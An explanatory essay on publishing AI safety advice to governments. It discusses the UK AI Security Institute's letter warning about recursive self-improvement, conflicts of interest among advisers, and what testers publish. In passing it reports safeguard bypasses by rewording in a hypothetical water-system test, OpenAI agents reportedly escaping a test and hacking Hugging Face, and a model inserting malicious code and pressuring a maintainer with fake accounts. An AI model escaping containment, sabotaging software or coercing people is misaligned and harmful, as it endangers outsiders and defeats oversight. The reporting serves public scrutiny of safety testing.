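# Should AI safety advisers publish the advice they give governments?

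## Who advises governments on AI safety and what publishing can mean

An AI safety adviser is a person or body that gives a government expert advice on the risks of advanced AI. For example, an adviser might assess how much a new model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, or whether its developers could lose control of it. Ministers rarely have the training to judge such questions, so they depend on people who do. Some advisers are civil servants. Others sit on boards that ministers appoint, run research groups or campaigns, or work for the companies that build the models.

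Some of this advice is public. The rest stays in government files or was never written down, and people disagree about whether more of it should be published. Publication lets outsiders see what ministers knew and when. It may also make advisers more guarded, reduce their access to models and ministers, or reveal dangerous details to people who might misuse them. Central banks and scientific committees have had much the same argument for decades.

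### The advisers

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and informs ministers about their risks. Britain set one up in November 2023, now called the AI Security Institute. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its work includes pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model before its developer releases it, but it cannot stop a release. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) described a body that is not a regulator, does not designate any system as safe and takes no responsibility for release decisions. Advice is therefore most of what it can offer a minister, and that advice depends on companies' voluntary pledges to give it access to their models.

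The American counterpart, a division of the Commerce Department, is smaller and has had more difficulties. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*) and has since changed its name twice. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

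Leaders also have personal advisers. Jade Leung was both the British Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026. The government announced the end of these two full-time roles in the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Much of a personal adviser's work is talk, so there may be no document to publish. It can also be hard to separate an institute from a leader's own staff. In July 2026 the government said in the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) that responsibility for the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

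Appointed expert boards meet from time to time, and their members usually keep other jobs. The European Union has several. A Scientific Panel of experts advises on the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A separate Advisory Forum openly includes interested parties. Its members elected one co-chair from a civil society group to represent non-commercial views and another from a Portuguese AI company to represent commercial ones, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In October 2026, Canada's Prime Minister launched a national advisory council whose members include the law professor Gillian Hadfield, according to Dino (2026), *Prime Minister launches national council to advise government on AI transformation*.

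Outside groups also advise governments, whether or not they are asked. Research organisations and campaign groups mostly want readers, so they publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), for example, argued that nobody should accept AI's high-stakes outputs on institutional faith without verifiable evidence. AI companies are a less straightforward case. They know more than anyone about unreleased models, have the most to gain or lose from what ministers decide, and can often reach those ministers directly. In late November 2026 the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were and what governments should do. The public knows this from the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), which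 gave Burnham's questions and conclusions but neither man's answers.

### Four kinds of advice

What these advisers produce comes in four kinds, and publication does something different to each.

- **Technical findings** describe what a model did under test, or what a body of research shows.
- **Policy recommendations** go further and tell a government what to do.
- **Records of discussion** show how a group of advisers reached its view. *Minutes* are an edited summary of a meeting, with or without names. A *transcript* is a near word-for-word record.
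- **Consultation responses** are written submissions to a government that has asked for views on a proposal.

Another laboratory can, at least in principle, repeat a test and show that a finding is wrong. A recommendation also depends on judgments about cost and what people value, which no test can settle, and it is more embarrassing than a finding for a minister who decides against it. Some advisers deliberately keep findings and recommendations separate. When the British government commissioned an international report on the state of AI safety science in 2023, it specified that the report would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. By contrast, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, exists partly to make them. Its November 2026 advice on AI is on its website as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial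 intelligence*.

Records of discussion expose people more than conclusions do, because they can show who changed their mind, who had not done the reading and who thought the minister's preferred plan was unwise. Consultation responses come mostly from outside government, often from respondents with money at stake. Publishing them shows the public what each respondent asked for.

"Publish the advice" is ambiguous, because a single letter to a minister can contain a finding, a recommendation and a sentence about who disagreed.

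### One warning and the ways to publish it

Suppose a company called Larch lends a safety institute its next model five weeks before release. The testers ask the model to break into a copy of a water company's control system. Its safeguards block the request. The testers then reword the request to get past them, and the model succeeds in 14 of 40 attempts. Of the seven staff who meet to discuss the result, five want to warn the minister and recommend that the government ask Larch to delay the release. The other two think that the copy was an unusually easy target and that 14 out of 40 overstates the danger. The head of the institute sends the minister a two-page letter recommending a delay.

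The institute could publish only its conclusion, that a forthcoming model has a serious weakness. It could add its reasoning about why success against a copy suggests danger to real water systems. It could also add the evidence, from the figure of 14 in 40 down to the exact wording of the requests, or publish the discussion, including what the two doubters said. Readers would have to take the institute's word for it if they saw only the conclusion, but they could repeat the attack if they saw the exact wording. A middle option is *redaction*, which means publishing a document with the sensitive parts removed.

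The *publication lag* is the time between giving advice and publishing it. If the letter comes out the next day, the public can press the minister and Larch before the decision is made, but publishing is riskier because Larch hasn't yet fixed the weakness. If it comes out after Larch has repaired the safeguards, most of the danger has passed, but it is too late to affect the release. After ten years, the letter is mainly useful to historians, though its writers might have wanted to know from the start that historians would read it.

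Advice can be published with or without *attribution*, which means naming the person who gave a piece of advice or held a view. The letter involves Larch, the institute's head and the two doubters, and the institute could treat their names differently. Minutes might say only that "two members had reservations", but in a team of seven, colleagues and reporters may soon guess who they are.

Advisers could publish their advice to everyone, to a committee of parliament, or only to cleared readers (people the state has vetted to see secret material). These audiences can overlap. For example, Burnham (2026) addressed *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* to the MPs who question prime ministers, and the government put the letter on its website the same day.

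Arrangements differ in who decides whether advice is published. The institute might be free to publish, or it might need the minister's permission. Larch might have a veto under the agreement that gave the testers access. A law might also require or forbid publication, leaving none of them a choice. In November 2026, the British Prime Minister asked the AI Security Institute to publish its letter of warning. Where the adviser or the government has discretion, it can practise *selective publication*, releasing some advice and withholding the rest. A minister who wants to look tough on AI companies would probably release the Larch letter, while one who had already promised Larch a smooth launch probably would not.

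The answers can differ between parts of the letter. The institute could show everything to cleared MPs immediately, announce its conclusion on the day Larch releases the model, publish the test results once Larch has fixed the safeguards, and never release the wording of the requests. People who say they favour or oppose publishing the letter might all be content with that.

### The case for publishing

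Published advice makes a government easier to hold to account, and it does so in a few distinct ways.

Publishing lets outsiders check the advice. Advisers make mistakes, and in the Larch case two of the institute's own staff think it has made one. An engineer at a real water company could say whether the copy was too easy a target. The British government used a version of this argument against the AI companies in 2023, when it pointed out that most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results. If a government ran the tests itself but kept the results secret, everyone else would still be unable to verify them. Outsiders also need to know the rules of the testing, and these are not always public. As of 10 September 2026, the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing advanced models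 that it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

When advice is published, outsiders can also see whether ministers followed it. If Larch's model later helps someone shut down a water supply, it matters a great deal whether advisers had warned the minister five weeks before its release. Ministers are free to reject advice, sometimes for good reasons, but publication means they have to give those reasons.

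Outsiders can also look for conflicts of interest. Most people who understand advanced AI have worked on it, often at the companies they now assess. The AI Security Institute presents this experience as a strength, noting that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. It probably is a strength, but if readers know who gave a piece of advice and where that person worked before, they can decide how much weight to give it.

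Each of these benefits depends on a different part of the document. Readers need the evidence to check the advice, the recommendation and its date to compare it with the decision, and the advisers' names to spot a conflict of interest. A one-line conclusion with no named author provides very little of any of these benefits.

The accountability argument would gain support from cases where an outside reader caught an error that insiders had missed, or where ministers changed course or had to explain themselves because the advice was public. It would lose support if advisers published for years and nobody used what they published. Unreleased models are particularly difficult for outsiders to check. Until Larch releases its model, no outsider can rerun the test, however much detail the institute publishes.

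### The three feared losses

The first worry is that advisers will be less candid if they expect the public to read their advice to a minister. They might replace "the model broke in 14 times out of 40" with "the model showed some capability under certain conditions". Advisers who doubt the danger might keep quiet in case a colleague later quotes them as having dismissed it, or the majority might soften its warning because a public false alarm would be humiliating. This tendency to say less, or to speak less frankly, because the words may become public is usually called the *chilling effect*. Many freedom of information laws exempt some internal advice partly for this reason.

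The best evidence on whether publicity makes advisers less candid would compare the same advisers in meetings they believed to be private and in meetings they knew would become public. Fewer objections and vaguer language in the public meetings would support the claim that it does, and no change would weaken it. An official's testimony that publicity would silence advisers is weaker evidence, because the official may also simply prefer privacy. Even in a good comparison, advisers might object less often in the public meetings because they have prepared better and agree more, or because they now give their blunt warnings by telephone. If they use the telephone, the minister still hears the warning, but the written record is less complete. That is a smaller loss than the minister never hearing it, but still a loss to anyone who later wants to know what happened.

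Publishing could reduce an adviser's influence with both companies and ministers. Larch lent its model voluntarily, and a company that sees its weaknesses reported in the newspapers may lend the next one later, for less time, or not at all. American testing also depends on companies' cooperation. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes a presidential order that asks companies to share previews of powerful new models before release. A minister who expects every warning to be leaked or published may ask for fewer in writing, or turn to a more discreet or more agreeable adviser. But working closely with government also carries risks. ABC News reported that when officials asked the American centre to report informally to the White House, critics feared that its findings would be muted in deference to the technology industry, while others expected it to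 gain prominence and perhaps money.

To test this, one would record how many models each company shares, how early and with how much access, before and after a critical report. A drop after publication, with no similar drop at institutes that stay silent, would support the worry. The worry would be weaker if an institute regularly published unwelcome results and kept its access. A company's threat to withdraw is poor evidence, because the threat is useful to the company whether or not it plans to follow through. Steady access can also mislead, because an institute afraid of losing its models may already have toned down its reports, leaving companies nothing to react to. On the government's side, one would check whether ministers ask a publishing adviser fewer questions or consult it later in a decision.

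The last fear is that the published text could help an attacker, who could reuse the exact wording that got round Larch's safeguards. A vaguer statement can help too, because someone who learns that a way round exists knows it is worth looking for. Government testers may have more to withhold than most. According to the UK government, only governments can test for some national security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A full account of such a test could reveal some of that knowledge.

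An attack that investigators traced to a published report would strongly support this fear. The absence of one proves little, since attackers seldom explain where they learned their methods. A better test could give two groups the same task, let only one read the document, and compare how far they get. If the same details were already in public research papers, or Larch had repaired the weakness before publication, the added danger should be small. Weighing publication against secrecy also has to include the people secrecy leaves exposed. An engineer at the water company can disconnect the control system from the internet the same day she reads the institute's warning, but won't know to do so if she never sees it.

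## The AI Security Institute's published letter to the British Prime Minister, 2026

The British government published a letter warning about AI one day after the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, received it. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the two directors of the AI Security Institute, sent him the four-page letter, dated Sunday 29 November 2026, to brief him on the growing risks from AI, including those that arise when companies use AI to build more capable AI. On Monday afternoon Burnham read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who each chair another House of Commons committee.

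The Liaison Committee first asked Burnham about a cyberattack the previous Friday on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. He said that the attackers had used AI tools and that he had "something significant to say about AI" at some point that afternoon, according to the official transcript, *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (Liaison Committee, 2026). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, later asked about AI systems that advance faster than anyone can make them safe. Burnham responded by reading out two passages of the letter and said he would publish all of it later that day. Byrne posted a transcript of the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

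Burnham's office released a press statement at 15:14 and the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) at 15:24. The institute also published the letter on its own website, under the directors' names, as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The publication lag was therefore about a day, but it mattered in the hearing because Byrne and his colleagues had to question Burnham about the letter after hearing only the extracts he had chosen.

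### What the letter says

In the first passage Burnham read out, the directors say that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They write that it is "highly uncertain" how far this will go. They are also unsure whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*.

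The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, an article for the public published the same day, describes the mechanism more fully. AI systems already write code, run experiments and, in some projects, test ideas of their own, while people set the priorities and judge the results. More capable AI can do more of this research, which can in turn produce more capable AI. If this loop speeds up, dangerous abilities such as hacking would arrive sooner, and testers would have less time to measure them and develop protections.

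The letter's figures are about hacking. Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need for it. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the institute found the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. If a model could manage a one-hour task in January, its successors a year later would manage tasks of just under three hours with a doubling time of eight months, or more than five hours with a doubling time of five months. These figures are good evidence that AI is improving quickly, but weaker evidence about whether AI's own contribution to research is the reason.

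The letter is blunter about protection. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quoted the directors as saying that today's safety techniques have significant limitations, with "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This means that nobody has shown the techniques will work for such systems, which is a weaker claim than saying they will fail.

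The second passage Burnham read out contains the institute's conclusion. The directors believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that on the present course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing serious harm. The staff were similarly cautious in their primer, and said there were reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up.

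Outsiders can't fully check the letter's claim about acceleration because companies keep some of the evidence private. Between August and October 2026, the research organisation METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public can't see material that might narrow the range. All of these estimates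 are consistent with the letter's statement that there is evidence of acceleration, but a government would have good reason to respond differently to 1.1 than to 2.9.

### Burnham's words and the institute's

Because the letter is public, anyone can compare what the Prime Minister said with what his advisers had told him. In the hearing, he was mostly faithful to their advice and read out "highly uncertain" both times it came up. The Prime Minister's Office was less careful in its statement, which doesn't include the word "uncertain". It quotes Burnham as saying that AI was advancing "towards systems that could build themselves without human control" and that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point". The statement does include a milder hedge, that "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development needs little or no human input, but the directors had written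 that they were highly uncertain whether AI could reach that point at all.

This need not be a distortion, since a prime minister can reasonably act on a danger that may never arise, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But Burnham himself decided that an uncertain danger called for urgent international action, and the letter makes it easier to distinguish his judgment from the institute's.

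Newspapers and agencies blurred that distinction a little further. Between the two extracts, Burnham said that the prospect of self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months". Byrne's transcript puts these words outside the quotation marks, as Burnham's own, and the Associated Press also attributed them to him, in a story ABC News published as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Reuters attributed them to the letter. If Byrne's punctuation is right, Reuters presented a politician's interpretation as an expert finding. The Associated Press reported that the institute believed its conclusion "though is not certain". Someone who is not certain might still be 90% sure, whereas "highly uncertain" would tell the minister that there was much more doubt.

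Burnham also cited a figure from outside the letter. Just after reading out the conclusion about people losing control of AI, he told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those attacks are a serious problem, but they involve people using AI as a weapon. A listener could easily have taken them as proof that people were losing control of AI.

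The published letter's phrase "highly uncertain" could describe a staff who all give the danger middling odds, or a staff split between people who think the danger is close and people who find it far-fetched. A minister might want to handle these cases differently, perhaps by asking the two camps in the second case what evidence would settle their disagreement. The letter, signed by two directors, doesn't show which case applies, but a record of the staff's discussion could.

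### How people received it

The letter got attention well beyond Britain. In *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* ("They know the most about AI safety in the world"), an article in the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called the letter ominous and wrote that it had raised eyebrows around the world and that its sender was not just anybody. Burnham also relied on the institute's reputation when he called it "a global asset" in the hearing.

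He then set out four principles: human control of AI at every level, openness from developers about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to them in 2027, when Britain leads it. Advisers who recommend no policy can still strengthen the case for one when a prime minister reads out their warning a few minutes before announcing his plans.

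That puts the institute in a difficult position, because other governments disagree with Burnham. The Associated Press contrasted his position with that of Donald Trump, who had written in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A month before the letter, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, had described the institute as "treading a delicate path" between keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments and responding to louder calls for regulation. A public warning that the Prime Minister uses to argue for international rules probably makes it harder to do both. It may also affect whether companies cooperate, though it would be hard to tell if the letter caused any later refusal, since Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, had reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic might keep new models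 from the institute.

Neither Reuters nor the Associated Press quoted anyone who disputed the letter's findings, but scepticism about its central idea was already in print. Two weeks earlier, Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, had called self-improving AI a speculative concept and tied it to the promises of the AI boom. Salvaggio noted that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, and that Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to go public benefits if investors believe its product will soon improve itself.

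This objection has some force against the companies' own claims but less against the letter, because the institute has no shares to sell and few people now doubt that AI does much of the work of building AI. Anthropic said in May that its model Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged into its software. People still disagree about how much faster this makes progress and how far the process can go, and the directors said they were unsure about both.

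But the institute has interests of its own. In the same press statement, Burnham's office said the institute would publish details of new international standards, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries and its independent evaluations to AI companies. Advisers who warn that oversight is falling behind may get more oversight work as a result. There is no sign that this influenced the letter, but outsiders can ask whether it did now that the letter is public.

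### Advice the government wanted people to see

Burnham chose to release a letter that supported what he was already planning to do. He told the committee that he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, and that conversations since then had been "pointing to a change in our posture". Byrne said the four principles echoed a report his own committee had published a couple of weeks earlier. The letter arrived on Sunday, probably too late to have produced the diplomatic plan that existed by Monday afternoon. More likely, the directors wrote down what they had been telling ministers for some time, when the Prime Minister had a use for it. The primer also suggests some preparation, because such articles usually take more than a day to write.

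If the directors expected publication, the letter is poor evidence on whether publicity makes advisers less candid. They may have written "highly uncertain" because they thought so, or because they were wary of raising a false alarm publicly. The letter is also poor evidence on whether publishing advice puts an adviser's influence at risk, because the Prime Minister wanted to quote the warning and so would not have been annoyed by its publication. As for security, the reported figures are broad trends, which would be of little use to an attacker.

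The release of a convenient letter is weak evidence that the public can rely on seeing what the institute tells Burnham, because a government that published only convenient letters would have released it too. If he had also published within a day a letter that embarrassed the government, that would be good evidence. For example, the directors might have written that companies' voluntary promises had failed and that Parliament should pass a law at once, while ministers preferred to wait for an international agreement.

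Selective publication also limited what the public could learn about that day's announcement. Burnham said that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and that his intervention came from the institute, the leading AI companies and other leaders. When Byrne asked what the companies thought of the principles, Burnham answered that some people in that world were worried by the acceleration and had called for intervention, which the companies might be expected to resist. People have only Burnham's summary of the companies' side, so they can't tell whether any company asked for rules that would mainly burden its competitors.

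MPs had found the institute harder to reach when they made the approach. In a letter to de Zoete on 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The delay may have an innocent explanation, since Burnham had only become Prime Minister in July and Parliament does not sit for much of the summer. The institute did eventually appear before the committee in public on 13 October, on a panel with senior officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Even so, the committee's wait was much longer than the day within which the institute's advice reached the public when the Prime Minister wanted to use it.

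### Jade Leung, Matt Clifford and advice nobody can read

Unlike the November letter, the advice that prime ministers get from their personal AI advisers is kept private. When Jade Leung gave up that job in September, the Cabinet Office said she had helped to shape the government's approach to advanced AI across public services, national security and economic growth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. Both are government actions, and the announcement did not say what she had recommended or which of her recommendations the two prime ministers she served had turned down.

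In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), published in May, Leung said that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with institutions such as governments. This is close to the worry in the letter from the previous November. Her general outlook was therefore public, but readers of the interview could not tell whether she had urged Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, to do anything about the problem.

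There are decent reasons for this privacy. A prime minister who knows little about AI needs to be able to ask an adviser basic questions and try out bad ideas, and few would do that in public. Leung also kept a role in government, as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Private advice is more worrying when the adviser goes to work for a company with a large stake in it.

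In 2026, Matt Clifford, an earlier adviser on AI to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter to Narayan on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it. She also asked how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic through ARIA, and whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal (stepping aside from particular decisions).

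Onwurah's questions were about ARIA, and publishing Clifford's old advice would not answer most of them. But his move also raises the question of whether, while advising the Prime Minister, he recommended anything that favoured companies like Anthropic, and whether his recommendations shifted as a job there became likely. Someone with his private advice and its dates could look for a pattern. Without it, people have only the order of his jobs, which is enough to make them suspicious but can't show whether the suspicion is justified. This is unfair to both the public and Clifford, because the papers might show that he gave advice Anthropic would have strongly opposed.

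The case of Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister and later became a senior adviser to Anthropic, is easier to examine. Some of what influenced Sunak was private too. He told The Star that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had said at a Downing Street meeting in 2023 that the pace of development surprised even them, and that meeting led to the institute. But his decisions as Prime Minister were public, and so was the official assessment of his new job. In the *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, the committee that reviewed the appointment noted that he had made many decisions affecting the technology and AI sectors and had been the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit. An adviser like Clifford has influence through the advice he gives the decision-maker, so if that advice stays private, people have much less to assess.

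In the same letter, Onwurah asked what the government made of an incident in July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. She also asked how confident the government was that developers tested their models properly before release. The institute's published warning about the limits of safety techniques is a partial answer, but it came twelve weeks after her letter, when Burnham chose to release it.

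Onwurah wanted a reply by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee chair, Byrne, about AI regulation and did not mention Clifford.

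## What AI safety institutes publish about the models they test

Letters to a prime minister are a small part of what a safety institute produces. Most of its advice begins as a test result, and the public sees only some of these results. For example, the testers could share the Larch result, 14 successful attacks in 40 attempts, first with Larch, then with ministers and security agencies, then with readers of Larch's safety report, and finally with everyone. At each step, someone can shorten the account or stop it from being shared further.

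### From the testers to the developer

Larch would be among the first to know the result. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan, the AI minister, described the British approach as working directly with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people use a system. The testers would have to tell Larch nearly everything, including the exact wording that got past the safeguards, because Larch can't block an attack it hasn't seen. Larch could also dispute the result, and might be right to, since it knows the model better than anyone.

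It is less clear whether Larch could stop the result from being shared further. In 2023 the UK government said it would ask companies to let the institute test without hindrance and share the results "as appropriate", but didn't say who would decide what was appropriate. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the British body then called itself, promised to restrict the release of proprietary information. Neither document gives developers a veto or rules one out. A company that lends its models voluntarily may not need a written veto, because it can decline to lend the next one.

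### Ministers and security agencies

A result can circulate widely inside government without becoming public. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the institute's findings inform daily contact with companies, national security partners and other countries. The National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists work closely with the institute. These recipients could use details that the public can't have, such as which kinds of control system are exposed. They could also ask the institute not to publish the result, and a minister could insist, since the institute is part of the government and no law guarantees its independence.

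The institute might also share the result with Larch's competitors. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell each other, so the UK government suggested in 2023 that the institute could act as a trusted go-between. If rewording a request defeats Larch's safeguards, it may also defeat other companies' safeguards, and the institute could warn them without naming Larch.

The American approach is similar, though security agencies have more control over it. The American centre, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2026, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. CAISI said that staff from across government may join its tests and that developers often supply models with some or all safeguards removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. CAISI's older arrangements with Anthropic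 and OpenAI continued on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A presidential order of 2 June then set up a separate, classified process for measuring how well models can hack. In a letter asking two White House officials for more openness, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, pointed out that the order lets the director of the National Security Agency, the electronic spying agency, decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers (Budd, 2026). Under that process, even Larch might have to wait for its own model's results.

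### The developer's safety report

AI companies usually release a *system card* or *model card* with a new model, describing the tests run on it and the risks found. The company writes the card and chooses what to include. The public often first learns what government testers found from these cards.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for its 5.6 model and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Transformer inferred that the British testers were better at the work. That may be right, since the British institute is far better funded. But companies can publish only what they are allowed to, so an agency that does some of its testing in classified settings would have fewer findings in public documents even if it found just as much.

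A card that lists weaknesses found by outsiders is good publicity if the company has already fixed them, because it shows customers that independent experts attacked the model and that the company acted on what they found. Larch would probably be happy to write that government testers had found a way past its safeguards and that it had fixed the problem. It would be less keen to add that the testers found another way past them after two more weeks. Readers can't tell which findings the company left out unless the institute publishes its own account.

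### What the British institute puts on its website

In a February 2024 statement, Britain's AI Safety Institute said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive or national security-related information. It said it would keep the details of its methods confidential.

The institute applied this rule to some early results in the same statement. In one experiment it asked a language model for career advice on behalf of invented teenagers. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time, compared with 13% when the parents were less affluent. The institute explained how and why it had built the profiles, so another laboratory could run nearly the same test. In another experiment its researchers and a partner company tried to get past models' safeguards. The institute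 reported only that basic rewording worked immediately and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours, without naming the models or giving the wording used.

In May 2024 the UK's AI Safety Institute published its first set of test results, covering five models and their abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology. It called the models red, purple, green, blue and yellow instead of naming them. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the institute knew which products these were, or whether it had tested the latest versions. All five were already available to the public, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report*. Withholding the names therefore did little for security, because an attacker could have tried every leading model. It mostly spared the companies a comparison, and customers who might have preferred the model with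 better safeguards could not tell which one it was.

The institute later became more specific. On 13 April 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) published an evaluation of a named model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It reported continued improvement in capture-the-flag contests, where a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks. This is useful to a hospital's security staff, who learn which company's model has improved at hacking and in what way, without learning how to make it attack anyone.

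The institute published the Frontier AI Trends Report, its first public overview of the field, in December 2025, between its publications on the coloured models and the named one. The report drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, in areas that included hacking, biology and chemistry, safeguards and the ability to act without supervision. It made no policy recommendations. The government gave transparency and public understanding as its reasons for publishing, but it also wanted the report to provide "visible proof of the UK's commitment to responsible AI development". A report on trends is useful to a minister or journalist who wants to know where AI is heading, but much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular model.

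The report's eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks was also soon out of date. The November letter noted that newer models had overtaken it by February, so anyone who had planned their defences around that figure would have been too relaxed. For trends like this one, frequent short updates would probably serve the public better than a thorough report every year or two.

The best evidence that the AI Security Institute will publish something unwelcome is its reporting on its own mistake. In July 2026, during its hacking tests, AI models took actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a piece of software and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute published an incident report and, on 23 October, a longer analysis of why the model had behaved that way, *Investigating alignment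 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The institute said no real-world harm had resulted but called the incident serious.

This was embarrassing for both the institute, whose test environment had failed to contain the model, and Anthropic, which had built the model. A body that published only flattering material would have kept quiet if it could, but the institute may not have been able to, because the incident affected outsiders who might have gone to the newspapers first. Anthropic published its own analysis, so it had evidently decided that it had little to gain from silence either. An unwelcome finding known only to the institute and the developer would be a harder test of the institute's openness, but outsiders wouldn't know if the institute withheld it.

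### The American centre and the Chinese models

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. It has published only a handful, and the best known are about Chinese models.

In late 2024, before it was renamed CAISI, the American centre joined the British institute in publishing test reports on two American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. After the renaming, its attention shifted to Chinese models. In September 2025 CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In May 2026 it found that a newer DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

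The difference has some ordinary reasons. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI needs no agreement to test them and has no partner to offend. In its AI Action Plan of 2025, the Trump administration also told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate", in particular on whether they repeat Communist Party talking points. But the pattern also suits the government. Reports that Chinese models are behind and less safe help American companies, while a report that an unreleased American model can break into a water company is bad for the company that built it and awkward for an administration that has promised not to hold the industry back.

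For example, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had launched the model a week earlier and planned to let people download it four days later. The testers had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert around 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model until then, averaged 11 steps, and "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5.

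The text names the two Chinese models but refers to the American ones only as a group. For someone running a company network, the American figure is more alarming. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer wouldn't get that performance, but a thief who stole one of the models might. The report is about the limits of a Chinese model, but it also contains a rare public measurement of how dangerous the American ones could be.

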